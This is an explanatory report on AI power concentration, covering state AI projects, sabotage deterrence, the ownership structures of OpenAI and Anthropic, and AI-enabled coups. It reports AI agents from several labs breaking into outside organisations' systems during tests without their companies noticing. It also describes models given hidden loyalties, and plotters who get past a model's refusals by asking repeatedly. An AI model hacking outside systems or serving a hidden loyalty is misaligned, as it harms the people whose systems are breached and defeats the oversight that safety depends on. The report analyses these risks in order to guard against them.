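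The department leads the mission and owns some of the compute, but it relies on companies for chips and frontier models. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, a supercomputer with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for Argonne National Laboratory. That is roughly 230,000 H100-equivalents, or a fifth of Colossus 2. Solstice would be very large for a scientific supercomputer, but a government would need many more like it to out-build the AI companies.

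In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The June directive told security agencies to use several suppliers, which they could not do if a national project merged the companies into one.

On September 29, Trump and six company leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the six leaders as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had recently admitted that their models had hacked outside organisations during tests. The companies promised "robust internal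 controls", a team to prevent such intrusions, an external auditor, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force or stated penalty, and Microsoft didn't sign it, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". No public authority receives the audits, which may be the accord's largest weakness (Görgen, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, 2026). Some of the promises repeated things the companies already did or had committed to. The accord does say it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

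On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, which reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). It is less ambitious than its name suggests, because Trump had just ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents, and Görgen notes that the order defines the new term exactly as existing law defines the old one.

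The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force asked the president's science advisers to assess risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Its members discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the task force has to reconcile sharply divided factions in the Cabinet. Clayton may let the industry set up its own regulatory body, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

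Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is building a system through which labs would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This could be the task force's most important work, because officials can't take control of a dangerous project or stop it if they don't know about it. But companies have been slow to report. Görgen writes that OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government health portal, but didn't tell the Australian government until September 10.

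### State direction in China

China's government directs AI more closely than Washington does, but it hasn't publicly merged the country's labs into one project either. The leading Chinese models come from competing companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Beijing influences them through funding, licences and purchasing rules. A state semiconductor fund set up in 2024 has 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion), and developers must register public chatbots with the internet regulator. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had ordered state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips.

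The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets concern AI use across the economy, and China's chip policy aims for independence from foreign suppliers, so neither looks like a rush to build superintelligence. But the Communist Party could order companies to pool their compute much more easily than an American president could, and foreign governments might not find out for some time.

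### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they expect other states to sabotage it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is now Meta's AI chief.

They think a rival would fear the project for two reasons. The United States might lose control of its AI, which would endanger every country. Or it might keep control and gain a "strategic monopoly", for instance by finding every nuclear submarine or building missile defences that made retaliation impossible. To prevent either outcome, a rival could spy on the project, secretly disrupt its training runs, launch cyberattacks on its power supply, or bomb its data centres.

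Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that the leading AI powers are already in it. Timing and information matter much more under MAIM than in nuclear deterrence, because a saboteur has to act before the project succeeds, while a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack.

A simple condition describes the rival's choice. It attacks if

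q × p × L > C

where q is the chance that sabotage works, p is the chance that the project would bring dominance, L is the rival's loss if it does, and C is the cost of attacking. If q = 0.5, L = 100 and C = 10, the rival attacks when p is above 10 / (0.5 × 100) = 0.2. The numbers are invented, but changing them shows which objections matter most.

| Situation | q | L | C | The rival attacks if p is above |
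|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Sabotage only delays the project and averts a quarter of the loss | 0.5 | 25 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Cyberattack on a hardened site | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 1 (so never) |
| Missile strike on a hardened site | 0.8 | 100 | 60 | 0.75 |
| The same strike, if dominance would be ten times as bad | 0.8 | 1,000 | 60 | 0.075 |

The condition leaves out the danger that the project loses control of its AI. If the rival puts the chance of this loss of control at 0.1 and thinks it would be just as bad as American dominance, the threshold for p in the starting case falls from 0.2 to 0.1. A state that can convince others its AI is safe therefore faces a slightly lower risk of sabotage.

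**Detection.** The rival has to act on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. If the true value is 0.5 but the rival thinks it is 0.1, it expects to gain 5 and lose 10 by attacking, so it does nothing. If the true value is a harmless 0.05 but the rival thinks it is 0.3, it expects to gain 15 and lose 10, so it attacks. Satellites can show roughly how many chips a site contains, but not whether they are being used to serve customers or to design the next model. Hendrycks and colleagues propose more surveillance of rival projects and more transparency about data centres. Transparency should reduce false alarms, but it is less likely to reveal a hidden breakthrough, because a government hiding one would choose what inspectors saw.

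**Red lines.** AI improves gradually, so there may be no obvious moment when p crosses the threshold. The two sides may also disagree about the threshold. Suppose the rival would lose 100 from American dominance, but Washington thinks it would lose only 50. Washington then puts the threshold at 0.4 and considers a project with p = 0.3 safe, but the rival's threshold is 0.2, so it attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on what counts as a destabilising project and say clearly how they would respond to one. They admit that defining these thresholds is a "wicked" problem, with no clear or permanent solution. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, which could help. However, Trump said soon afterwards that he hadn't wanted to do anything because America was leading.

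**Escalation.** *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that deterrence by sabotage could start a war. C includes retaliation, so this objection also affects whether the threat of sabotage is credible. In the starting case, an attack is worth at most 50 to the rival, even if the project is certain to bring dominance. Any threat of retaliation that raises C above 50 would therefore protect the project completely. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to make such a threat by using nuclear deterrence to protect its data centres. This might still fail against a government that thought American dominance would be as bad as a nuclear war.

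Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a rival can start with covert sabotage, which is much less likely to lead to war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. This would make an attack less likely to lead to war, but it would also lower C. A government may be reluctant to take this advice, because it would make its own project easier to attack.

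**Hardened sites.** If a project becomes very resistant to cyberattack, q falls. *Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence would then depend on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable. As the table shows, the rival would never launch a cyberattack on a hardened site and would bomb it only if it thought dominance was likely. The rival might also attack earlier, while sabotage still worked. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, and they want states to prepare cyberattacks on data centres in advance. Today's sites do seem relatively easy to sabotage, because they are large and need a great deal of power and cooling, but a project that a government designed from the start to survive attack may not be.

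*Against racing to AGI* also argues that deterrence would slow AI progress but not stop it permanently. If each attack only delays the project, the rival has to keep attacking and risks retaliation every time.

The nuclear precedents are mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. In 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including one inside a mountain. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China both have them, so covert sabotage to slow a project seems much more plausible between them than an attack that would end it. Deterrence might make an open bid for dominance slower and riskier,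 but relying on it to prevent such a bid would be unwise.

### State control compared with company control

A state project would probably be more secure against spies, because governments can vet staff, isolate networks and call on their own intelligence agencies. AI companies' recent record is poor. Görgen recounts that OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the securities regulator without the company noticing, and that outside researchers discovered it. According to a New York Times report he cites, OpenAI employees had warned that the company wasn't monitoring new models adequately during tests, and were told the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

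But government secrecy is far from perfect. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. A single project would also put the best model weights and methods in one organisation, so a spy could steal more and an attack could do more damage.

In principle, a state project is more accountable, because voters can remove the president and Congress controls the budget, while the companies' accord leaves their own boards to judge them. Aschenbrenner trusts American checks and balances because they "have held for over 200 years". But those checks work badly when few people know what the government is doing. Harry Truman learned the full details of the Manhattan Project only after he became president, and most members of Congress who funded it didn't know what it was for. A state project would also leave no private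 developer able to refuse the government, as Anthropic did when it kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it could give a small group inside the government a chance to seize power. It would be more accountable than a company only if courts and a fair number of legislators could examine its work.

A merged project would end the race between American companies, so no lab would have to rush its tests to beat another to market. But it would probably intensify the race with China. Trump describes AI as a contest with no second place, and a national project would give Beijing good reason to believe he means it. *Against racing to AGI*, however, argues that mutual deterrence could slow both countries, since each would hold back to avoid provoking the other.

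The long lead that Aschenbrenner wants as a safety margin would also give China more reason to attack. In the starting case, a merger that raised p from 0.1 to 0.3 would push the project past the rival's threshold of 0.2. Keeping the companies separate would hold p down only while none of them pulled far ahead. If one did, its private ownership would do little to reassure Beijing, because Washington could quickly take control of the company.

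## Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic

Unless a government intervenes, the people who run a leading AI company decide how to use its models and chips. The founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic worried about this control and designed unusual ownership structures to limit it, but the cost of compute has put pressure on both structures.

### The fear of an AGI dictatorship

Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's early years comes from emails that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk and OpenAI each publicised the emails that helped their case, so the collection is incomplete. But the emails are better evidence than the founders' current accounts because the founders wrote them years before the dispute.

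In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. In June, Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide what that meant in unclear cases. Musk agreed.

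They launched OpenAI that December as a nonprofit that would share its research. Within a month, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. Sutskever worried that someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware could use published methods to build an unsafe system.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that AGI would take far more compute than donations could buy, and they discussed starting a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. On September 20, Sutskever objected in an email to Musk and Altman, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, another founder. He argued that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Sutskever shared Musk's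 fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship", but he thought it made no sense to respond by creating a company in which Musk could become a dictator.

Musk had said he would give up control of the company later, but Sutskever wrote in an email that he doubted Musk would still want to once it was making real progress. In the same email, Sutskever asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to staying. He left the board in February 2018.

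### The reported plan to sell access to rival states

Also in 2017, OpenAI's leaders reportedly discussed playing governments against one another. Page Hedley, a policy and ethics adviser, had suggested avoiding an arms race through an international body for cooperation on AI safety. Brockman instead proposed that OpenAI could, for instance, start a bidding war between powers such as China and Russia, which would pay because they feared being left behind, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, compared the plan to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

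IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia* (2026) says The Atlantic later reported a plan concerning access to future AGI for the United States, China and Russia. It lists the plan among the proposals that deepened tensions before Dario Amodei left to start Anthropic. The two reports may describe the same plan, but the difference between them matters because equal access for three rivals might stop any of them from dominating the others, whereas an auction would sell the advantage to the highest bidder.

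OpenAI calls the New Yorker's description "ridiculous", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. Hedley and Clark worked at OpenAI at the time, although Clark later co-founded Anthropic and so has a stake in OpenAI's reputation. Al-Sibai's *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War* reported that Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a similar claim in a podcast interview, but he joined OpenAI years after the discussions and had heard the claim "from multiple people". The discussions probably took place, but none of these accounts shows that OpenAI made such an offer to a government.

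### How OpenAI's board lost

In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money but capped their profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to OpenAI's nonprofit, whose board still controlled the company. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and had committed about $13 billion by 2023, and it also supplied the compute.

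OpenAI's board used its control on November 17, 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive. The directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises reporting in The Atlantic that they had already found him not fully forthcoming on several subjects, including a breach of the company's procedure for reviewing new products. Sutskever had told three directors that he didn't think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI".

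After OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Many also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview that his company had the people, the compute, the data and the rights to OpenAI's technology, and was "below them, above them, around them". Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

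The board had full legal power to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make the staff stay, and the company's main supplier was ready to give those employees chips elsewhere. The directors also weakened their position by giving employees almost no explanation. An independent review later found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, but that his conduct hadn't required his removal.

### OpenAI after the recapitalisation

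In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the company. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. Investors were also pressing OpenAI to restructure. SoftBank had promised up to $40 billion but could cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025.

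OpenAI completed the recapitalisation in October 2025, replacing the capped profits with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, and those directors can dismiss Altman. But at first nearly the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards, so the Foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves.

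Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity he helped fund. In May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted the finding. The court therefore left the new structure in place without deciding whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises.

A safety committee of the Foundation can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Which teams get chips is a more ordinary management decision, and outsiders have much less influence over it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, that worked on controlling superintelligence. Leike resigned in May 2024, saying the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI disbanded it that month. Someone who wanted to redirect OpenAI's research would need to persuade its executives or replace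 them.

Microsoft has less power over OpenAI's compute than it had in 2023. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services but no longer had to give Microsoft the first chance to supply new capacity. With several suppliers, OpenAI could better survive a dispute with one of them, but it has to keep raising money from investors or earning it from customers to make the promised payments.

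### Anthropic's trust and founder share

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and designed a different structure, which they revised before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
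| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors whom the trust doesn't elect |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |

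Classes T, F and E give their holders no share of the profits. Class A holders have a share of the profits but generally can't change the result of a vote, because the other classes have 50.1% of the vote. Anthropic can't dilute the founders' control by issuing more stock.

A majority of Anthropic's seven founders decides how the Class F share votes, so four people can control it. If they can't reach a majority, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who serve as chief executive and president, would need support from two of the other five founders to form a majority.

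The founders have each promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg also reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. The seven therefore own about 10% of Anthropic and would own about 2% after the gifts, but they would still hold 50.1% of the vote. They may also keep the ordinary votes attached to the shares they donate. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable agreements that let Dario Amodei vote charities' shares.

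The Anthropic founders' control ends once their Founder LLC has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. A founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). Reuters, describing an early copy of the filing, also counted founders' successors toward the three, so the arrangement could last a long time. Once it ends, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to another Reuters story, in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Staggered terms are an old defence against hostile takeovers because they prevent a buyer from replacing the whole board at one meeting.

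### Who could dismiss Amodei

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and those four could dismiss Amodei even if the other three voted to keep him. That makes the trust the most important formal check on him. The trustees own no Anthropic stock, and Anthropic (2026) describes them as independent of its managers and investors. In October, four of the five seats were filled, by Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health executive, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good corporate governance body but not an AI safety body. His worry seems reasonable, since trustees who depend on the company's own experts to explain a technical danger may learn of it too late or find it hard to overrule those experts.

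The trust has also been slow to use its powers. When *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the arrangements in early October, one of the trust's four board seats had been vacant since May. The board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Amodei broke ties except where he had a conflict of interest. He presumably couldn't have used that vote to save his own job, but on other questions the trust had given up its majority by leaving the seat empty.

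According to Mowshowitz, the trust's power has no expiry date, but the founders and employees together can overrule it. This gives them a formal version of the power that Altman's supporters used in 2023. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei and most of the staff wanted him back, the trust would probably lose. It would be much stronger if employees shared its concerns. Employees who leave for a competitor, even in protest, lose their Class E stock and the vote that comes with it.

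The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, as loops notes. Hardly anyone can hold them to account except the founders and employees acting together. Anthropic has planned for the possibility that someone not committed to its mission acquires the trust's share. The directors would then still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, but they would answer to the new holder, who could replace them.

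Several of the people who would handle a conflict with Amodei are close to him. His sister chairs the board and sits on the nominations and governance committee, which Nasdaq normally requires to be independent. Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board, which makes it a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules.

### Chips and money from companies without votes

Anthropic's executives have used their freedom to decide how compute is used. Anthropic says it chose not to build image and video generators, which might have sold well, so that it could use the chips for its research and safety priorities. Tom Brown, one of the seven founders, is the executive in charge of compute. The trust could change such priorities only indirectly, by electing different directors. It receives advance notice of some decisions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to loops.

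Amazon and Google have almost no votes at Anthropic, but Anthropic needs their chips and money. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, and that Amazon's funding depends on milestones too. Anthropic has blacked out the targets, so outsiders can't tell how easily either company could withhold the money. Broadcom, a chip company, agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes in place of chip rent. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued while Anthropic is in breach.

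Anthropic's compute contracts bind it more tightly than they bind some of its suppliers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Its customers can leave at any time, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). If sales fell, Anthropic would still owe this money, and its founders would find it much harder to put safety ahead of revenue, whatever their voting rights.

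SpaceX can cut off Anthropic's compute faster than any other supplier. Either company can end their two agreements on 90 days' notice (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). SpaceX could give notice on one from January 2027 and on the other from March, ending both by the end of May. At full delivery, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. It expects its longer-term commitments to cost about $46 billion in the year to September 2027. These figures overstate SpaceX's share of Anthropic's chips because its compute costs more per unit, but losing it would still harm Anthropic severely.

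Musk, who tried and failed to get control of OpenAI in 2017, runs SpaceX, which supplies a large part of Anthropic's compute and also develops competing models. He can take that compute away in three months. SpaceX would lose the revenue, which is a good reason not to do it, but that might not stop Musk if he thought Anthropic was about to pull far ahead.

### Whether insulation makes the companies safer

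Anthropic defends its structure by arguing that shareholders may want faster growth than is good for the world. It warns investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests, including in the long term, and calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Its best evidence is that it has restricted access to models that are unusually good at hacking, and that it kept two limits on military use despite the Pentagon's threats to its business, when ordinary shareholders might have demanded that it give way.

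OpenAI's history supports part of this defence. In 2023 the board tried to hold the chief executive to account, and investors pushed to restore him. Giving investors more power would have further weakened the board's check on him.

Critics answer that founders make mistakes too, and that insulating them removes people who could correct them. Reuters gives the example of Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls through special shares. Meta resisted shareholder proposals on children's safety for years and agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over the issue. Defenders of founder control could cite data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, reported by Lichtenberg. Technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock beat comparable companies by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4. But good returns for shareholders don't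 show that a company treated everyone else well.

The critics' argument is stronger against the founders than against shareholders in general. Anthropic could have protected its trust from investors without giving seven executives most of the remaining votes. Sutskever's objection to Musk also applies here, since the structure depends on people keeping their present intentions as their power grows. It applies less strongly because four founders have to agree and the trust can still replace most of the board.

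Going public has given outsiders information about Anthropic, but not control over it. In early October, loops complained that Anthropic hadn't published the trust agreement. Less than three weeks later, the company had to file it with the securities regulator, along with many of its contracts. Investors then bought a record $81.3 billion of stock, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, knowing that they would have little say.

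OpenAI's answer to concentrated power is still wide access. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, June 2026) proposed sharing the benefits of AGI with billions of people, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone*. But customers can't dismiss Altman or decide what the next model learns, and OpenAI can change what it sells them.

Employees have so far been the fastest check on these companies, though in 2023 OpenAI's staff used their power to protect the chief executive. That power depends on the company needing them. If Claude keeps taking over more of Anthropic's research, a threat by most of the staff to quit will matter less to whoever controls the chips.

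## How a small group could use AI to seize power

OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman his job back in 2023 because the company couldn't run without them. Rulers depend on people in much the same way. A president who wants to shut down parliament needs soldiers to surround it, officials to carry out the decrees, and enough people at work to keep basic services running. Any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist.

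An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI where earlier plotters needed human supporters. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a leader with enough AI labour might not need any human supporters. No such coup is known to have happened, and no army has yet given machines enough of its soldiers' work to make the most extreme versions possible.

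### Why plotters need so many people

On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force. Lawmakers got into the building and voted within hours to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon four months later. It credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

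Soldiers in a coup often try to guess what other soldiers will do. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on research which found that visible signs of control and expectations about who will support the plotters influence whether military units comply. A few battalions have sometimes been enough to carry out a coup, provided they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Mature democracies have had very few, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too.

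A plot is also harder to hide when more people are involved. If each participant independently has a 1% chance of giving it away, a plot with 10 people stays secret about 90% of the time, one with 100 people about 37% of the time, and one with 1,000 people about 0.004% of the time.

If one copy of an AI model is willing to help plotters seize power, nearly all of its copies probably are, so using more copies barely raises the chance of exposure. The plotters may have no workforce at all if the model is unwilling. Whether they can use the model this way therefore depends a great deal on how its developer trained it.

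But an AI's refusal is easier to get around than a soldier's. A colonel who turns down a plotter remembers the conversation and can report it, while a fresh copy of a model has no record of it. Unless somebody keeps and reads the logs, the plotter can rephrase the request and try again. If a model refuses 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, a plotter who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting help at least once.

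### What AI would change

Forethought considers AI that is better than the top human experts at weapons design, strategy, hacking and other skills useful for taking power. Forethought identifies three developments that would make a coup much easier: AI workforces that obey institutional leaders, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

**Loyal workforces.** A president could press for military and government AI to put presidential orders first, and being commander-in-chief would provide a respectable reason to ask. Developers might train the systems to follow both the law and the president without deciding which takes priority when they conflict. During a war or an emergency, few officials would want to delay deployment to settle that question.

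The size of such a workforce depends on the leader's supply of chips. If each chip did the work of 26 full-time employees, about 77,000 chips would supply as many hours of labour as the roughly two million civilians who work for the US federal government. At a more cautious 6.6 employees per chip, it would take about 300,000 chips. Neither figure accounts for jobs that require physical work, such as surgery or guarding a border. Forethought thinks an AI company could run far more copies, 1 billion to 10 billion by 2030, if each were as efficient as a human brain. The argument holds without that assumption, since even a large ministry has only tens of thousands of staff.

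Whoever runs a data centre can shut down the AI workforce that runs on it, which gives a leader a reason to want the government to control the chips. In June 2026, the president told national-security agencies to keep operational control of their AI systems, which protected them from interference by a company. But this control would also leave fewer outsiders able to stop the systems from being misused.

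**Hidden loyalties.** An AI has a hidden loyalty if it appears to serve an institution but works for somebody else. Forethought thinks the greatest danger comes from senior people at AI companies, because they control how the models are made. Planting a hidden loyalty would be very difficult today, since many employees work on a leading model and some would probably notice. If AI did most of the research, fewer people would be able to notice, and one generation of systems could pass the loyalty to the next. By the time an army tested a system it was buying, the loyalty might have been passed down through several generations.

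Control of compute matters less here than control of the development process. Changing an existing model takes much less compute than training it, so a regulator who tracked only a company's total chip use would probably miss the change. Detailed records of who ran each job would be more useful.

**Exclusive access.** Anthropic already gives Mythos 5 only to selected organisations, for good safety reasons. Forethought expects companies to restrict more capable systems further, perhaps excluding most of their own staff, while chief executives and senior officials demand full access. These people also influence who gets chips. If eight chips can run 50 copies of an AI system, an executive at a company with a million chips could run 62,500 copies by diverting 1% of them to a private project. An outsider would have trouble noticing such a small share of the company's total.

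Forethought describes four ways to seize power with military AI:

| Route | What the plotters would do | What they would need first | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | Order weapons that obey one leader to take the capital | Widespread autonomous weapons | Several officials must approve large operations, and a court might veto them |
| Hidden loyalty | Command those weapons from outside the chain of command | Widespread autonomous weapons | Independent AI developers design different systems |
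| Hacking | Disable some weapons and take over others | Widespread autonomous weapons and a large lead in hacking | Defenders use the best AI to secure the weapons first |
| Secret build-up | Have robots manufacture a private arsenal | Automated factories and a large lead in weapons research | Governments supervise weapons research and factories that could switch to weapons |

The secret build-up seems the least plausible, because a company would have to hide factories, power lines and deliveries of raw materials as well as its research. Even in Forethought's scenario, the company builds its factories openly and converts them when the government tries to break it up.

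A leader could also use AI to take power more conventionally, without robot soldiers. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could investigate the taxes, permits and old emails of every political opponent while leaving supporters alone. In another of Forethought's scenarios, the plotters hack an AI adviser that most officers rely on, so that it tells them all at once that the coup has already succeeded. Ordinary coups are decided by officers guessing which side will win, and this would exploit that guessing with far fewer chips than replacing an army would need.

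### How likely one writer thinks it is

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post from Forethought's newsletter, estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would put the risk at about 12%, plus whatever risk remains if either fails.

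Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who allies with a leading AI company. Routes led only by the heads of AI companies add up to about 8%. nonplus thinks companies are less likely to succeed because their own governments can see them becoming too powerful and have the means to stop them. The June order against Anthropic supports this reasoning.

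If an autocracy overtook the democracies, its rulers wouldn't need a coup, because they would already control their own country and would extend that control to everyone else. This would be a much smaller change for the almost six billion people who, according to 80,000 Hours, already live in countries without free and fair elections. The Chinese Communist Party's Politburo began its current term with 24 members, so even all of them ruling together would count as rule by a small group.

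Efforts to keep an autocracy from overtaking the democracies can make it more likely that a small group seizes power within a democracy. Export controls that preserve the American lead make overtaking harder. A national project might too, but it would put the leading AI developer and the head of government in one chain of command.

The percentages are weak evidence. They combine the writer's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The writer gives wide ranges, and there are no past cases to check the percentages against because nobody has had superintelligence to misuse.

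Small disagreements about the probability of each step can become large when the probabilities are multiplied. If a route to power has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success if the earlier ones succeed, the whole route has about a 6% chance. At 40% per step it has under 3%, and at 60% it has about 13%. Few people can tell a 50% chance of an unprecedented event from a 60% one. The reasons for ranking governments above companies are more informative than the numbers, though the ranking relies on the same judgment.

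### Who might resist

If rivals stayed as close to the leading company as Cotra found them in June, they could inspect its systems and advise whoever was defending the government. This works best against a company acting alone. If the president is one of the plotters, the government can take rivals' models offline or order their cloud providers to cut them off.

Courts are slow and have no troops to enforce their rulings. Judge Lin ruled on the Pentagon's blacklist nearly six months after it began, and South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to remove a president whose attempt to impose martial law had failed overnight. Judges would be more useful earlier, while a leader was still replacing officials with AI, but they would have to recognise the danger before anyone had used the systems unlawfully. They might also give in to a popular president.

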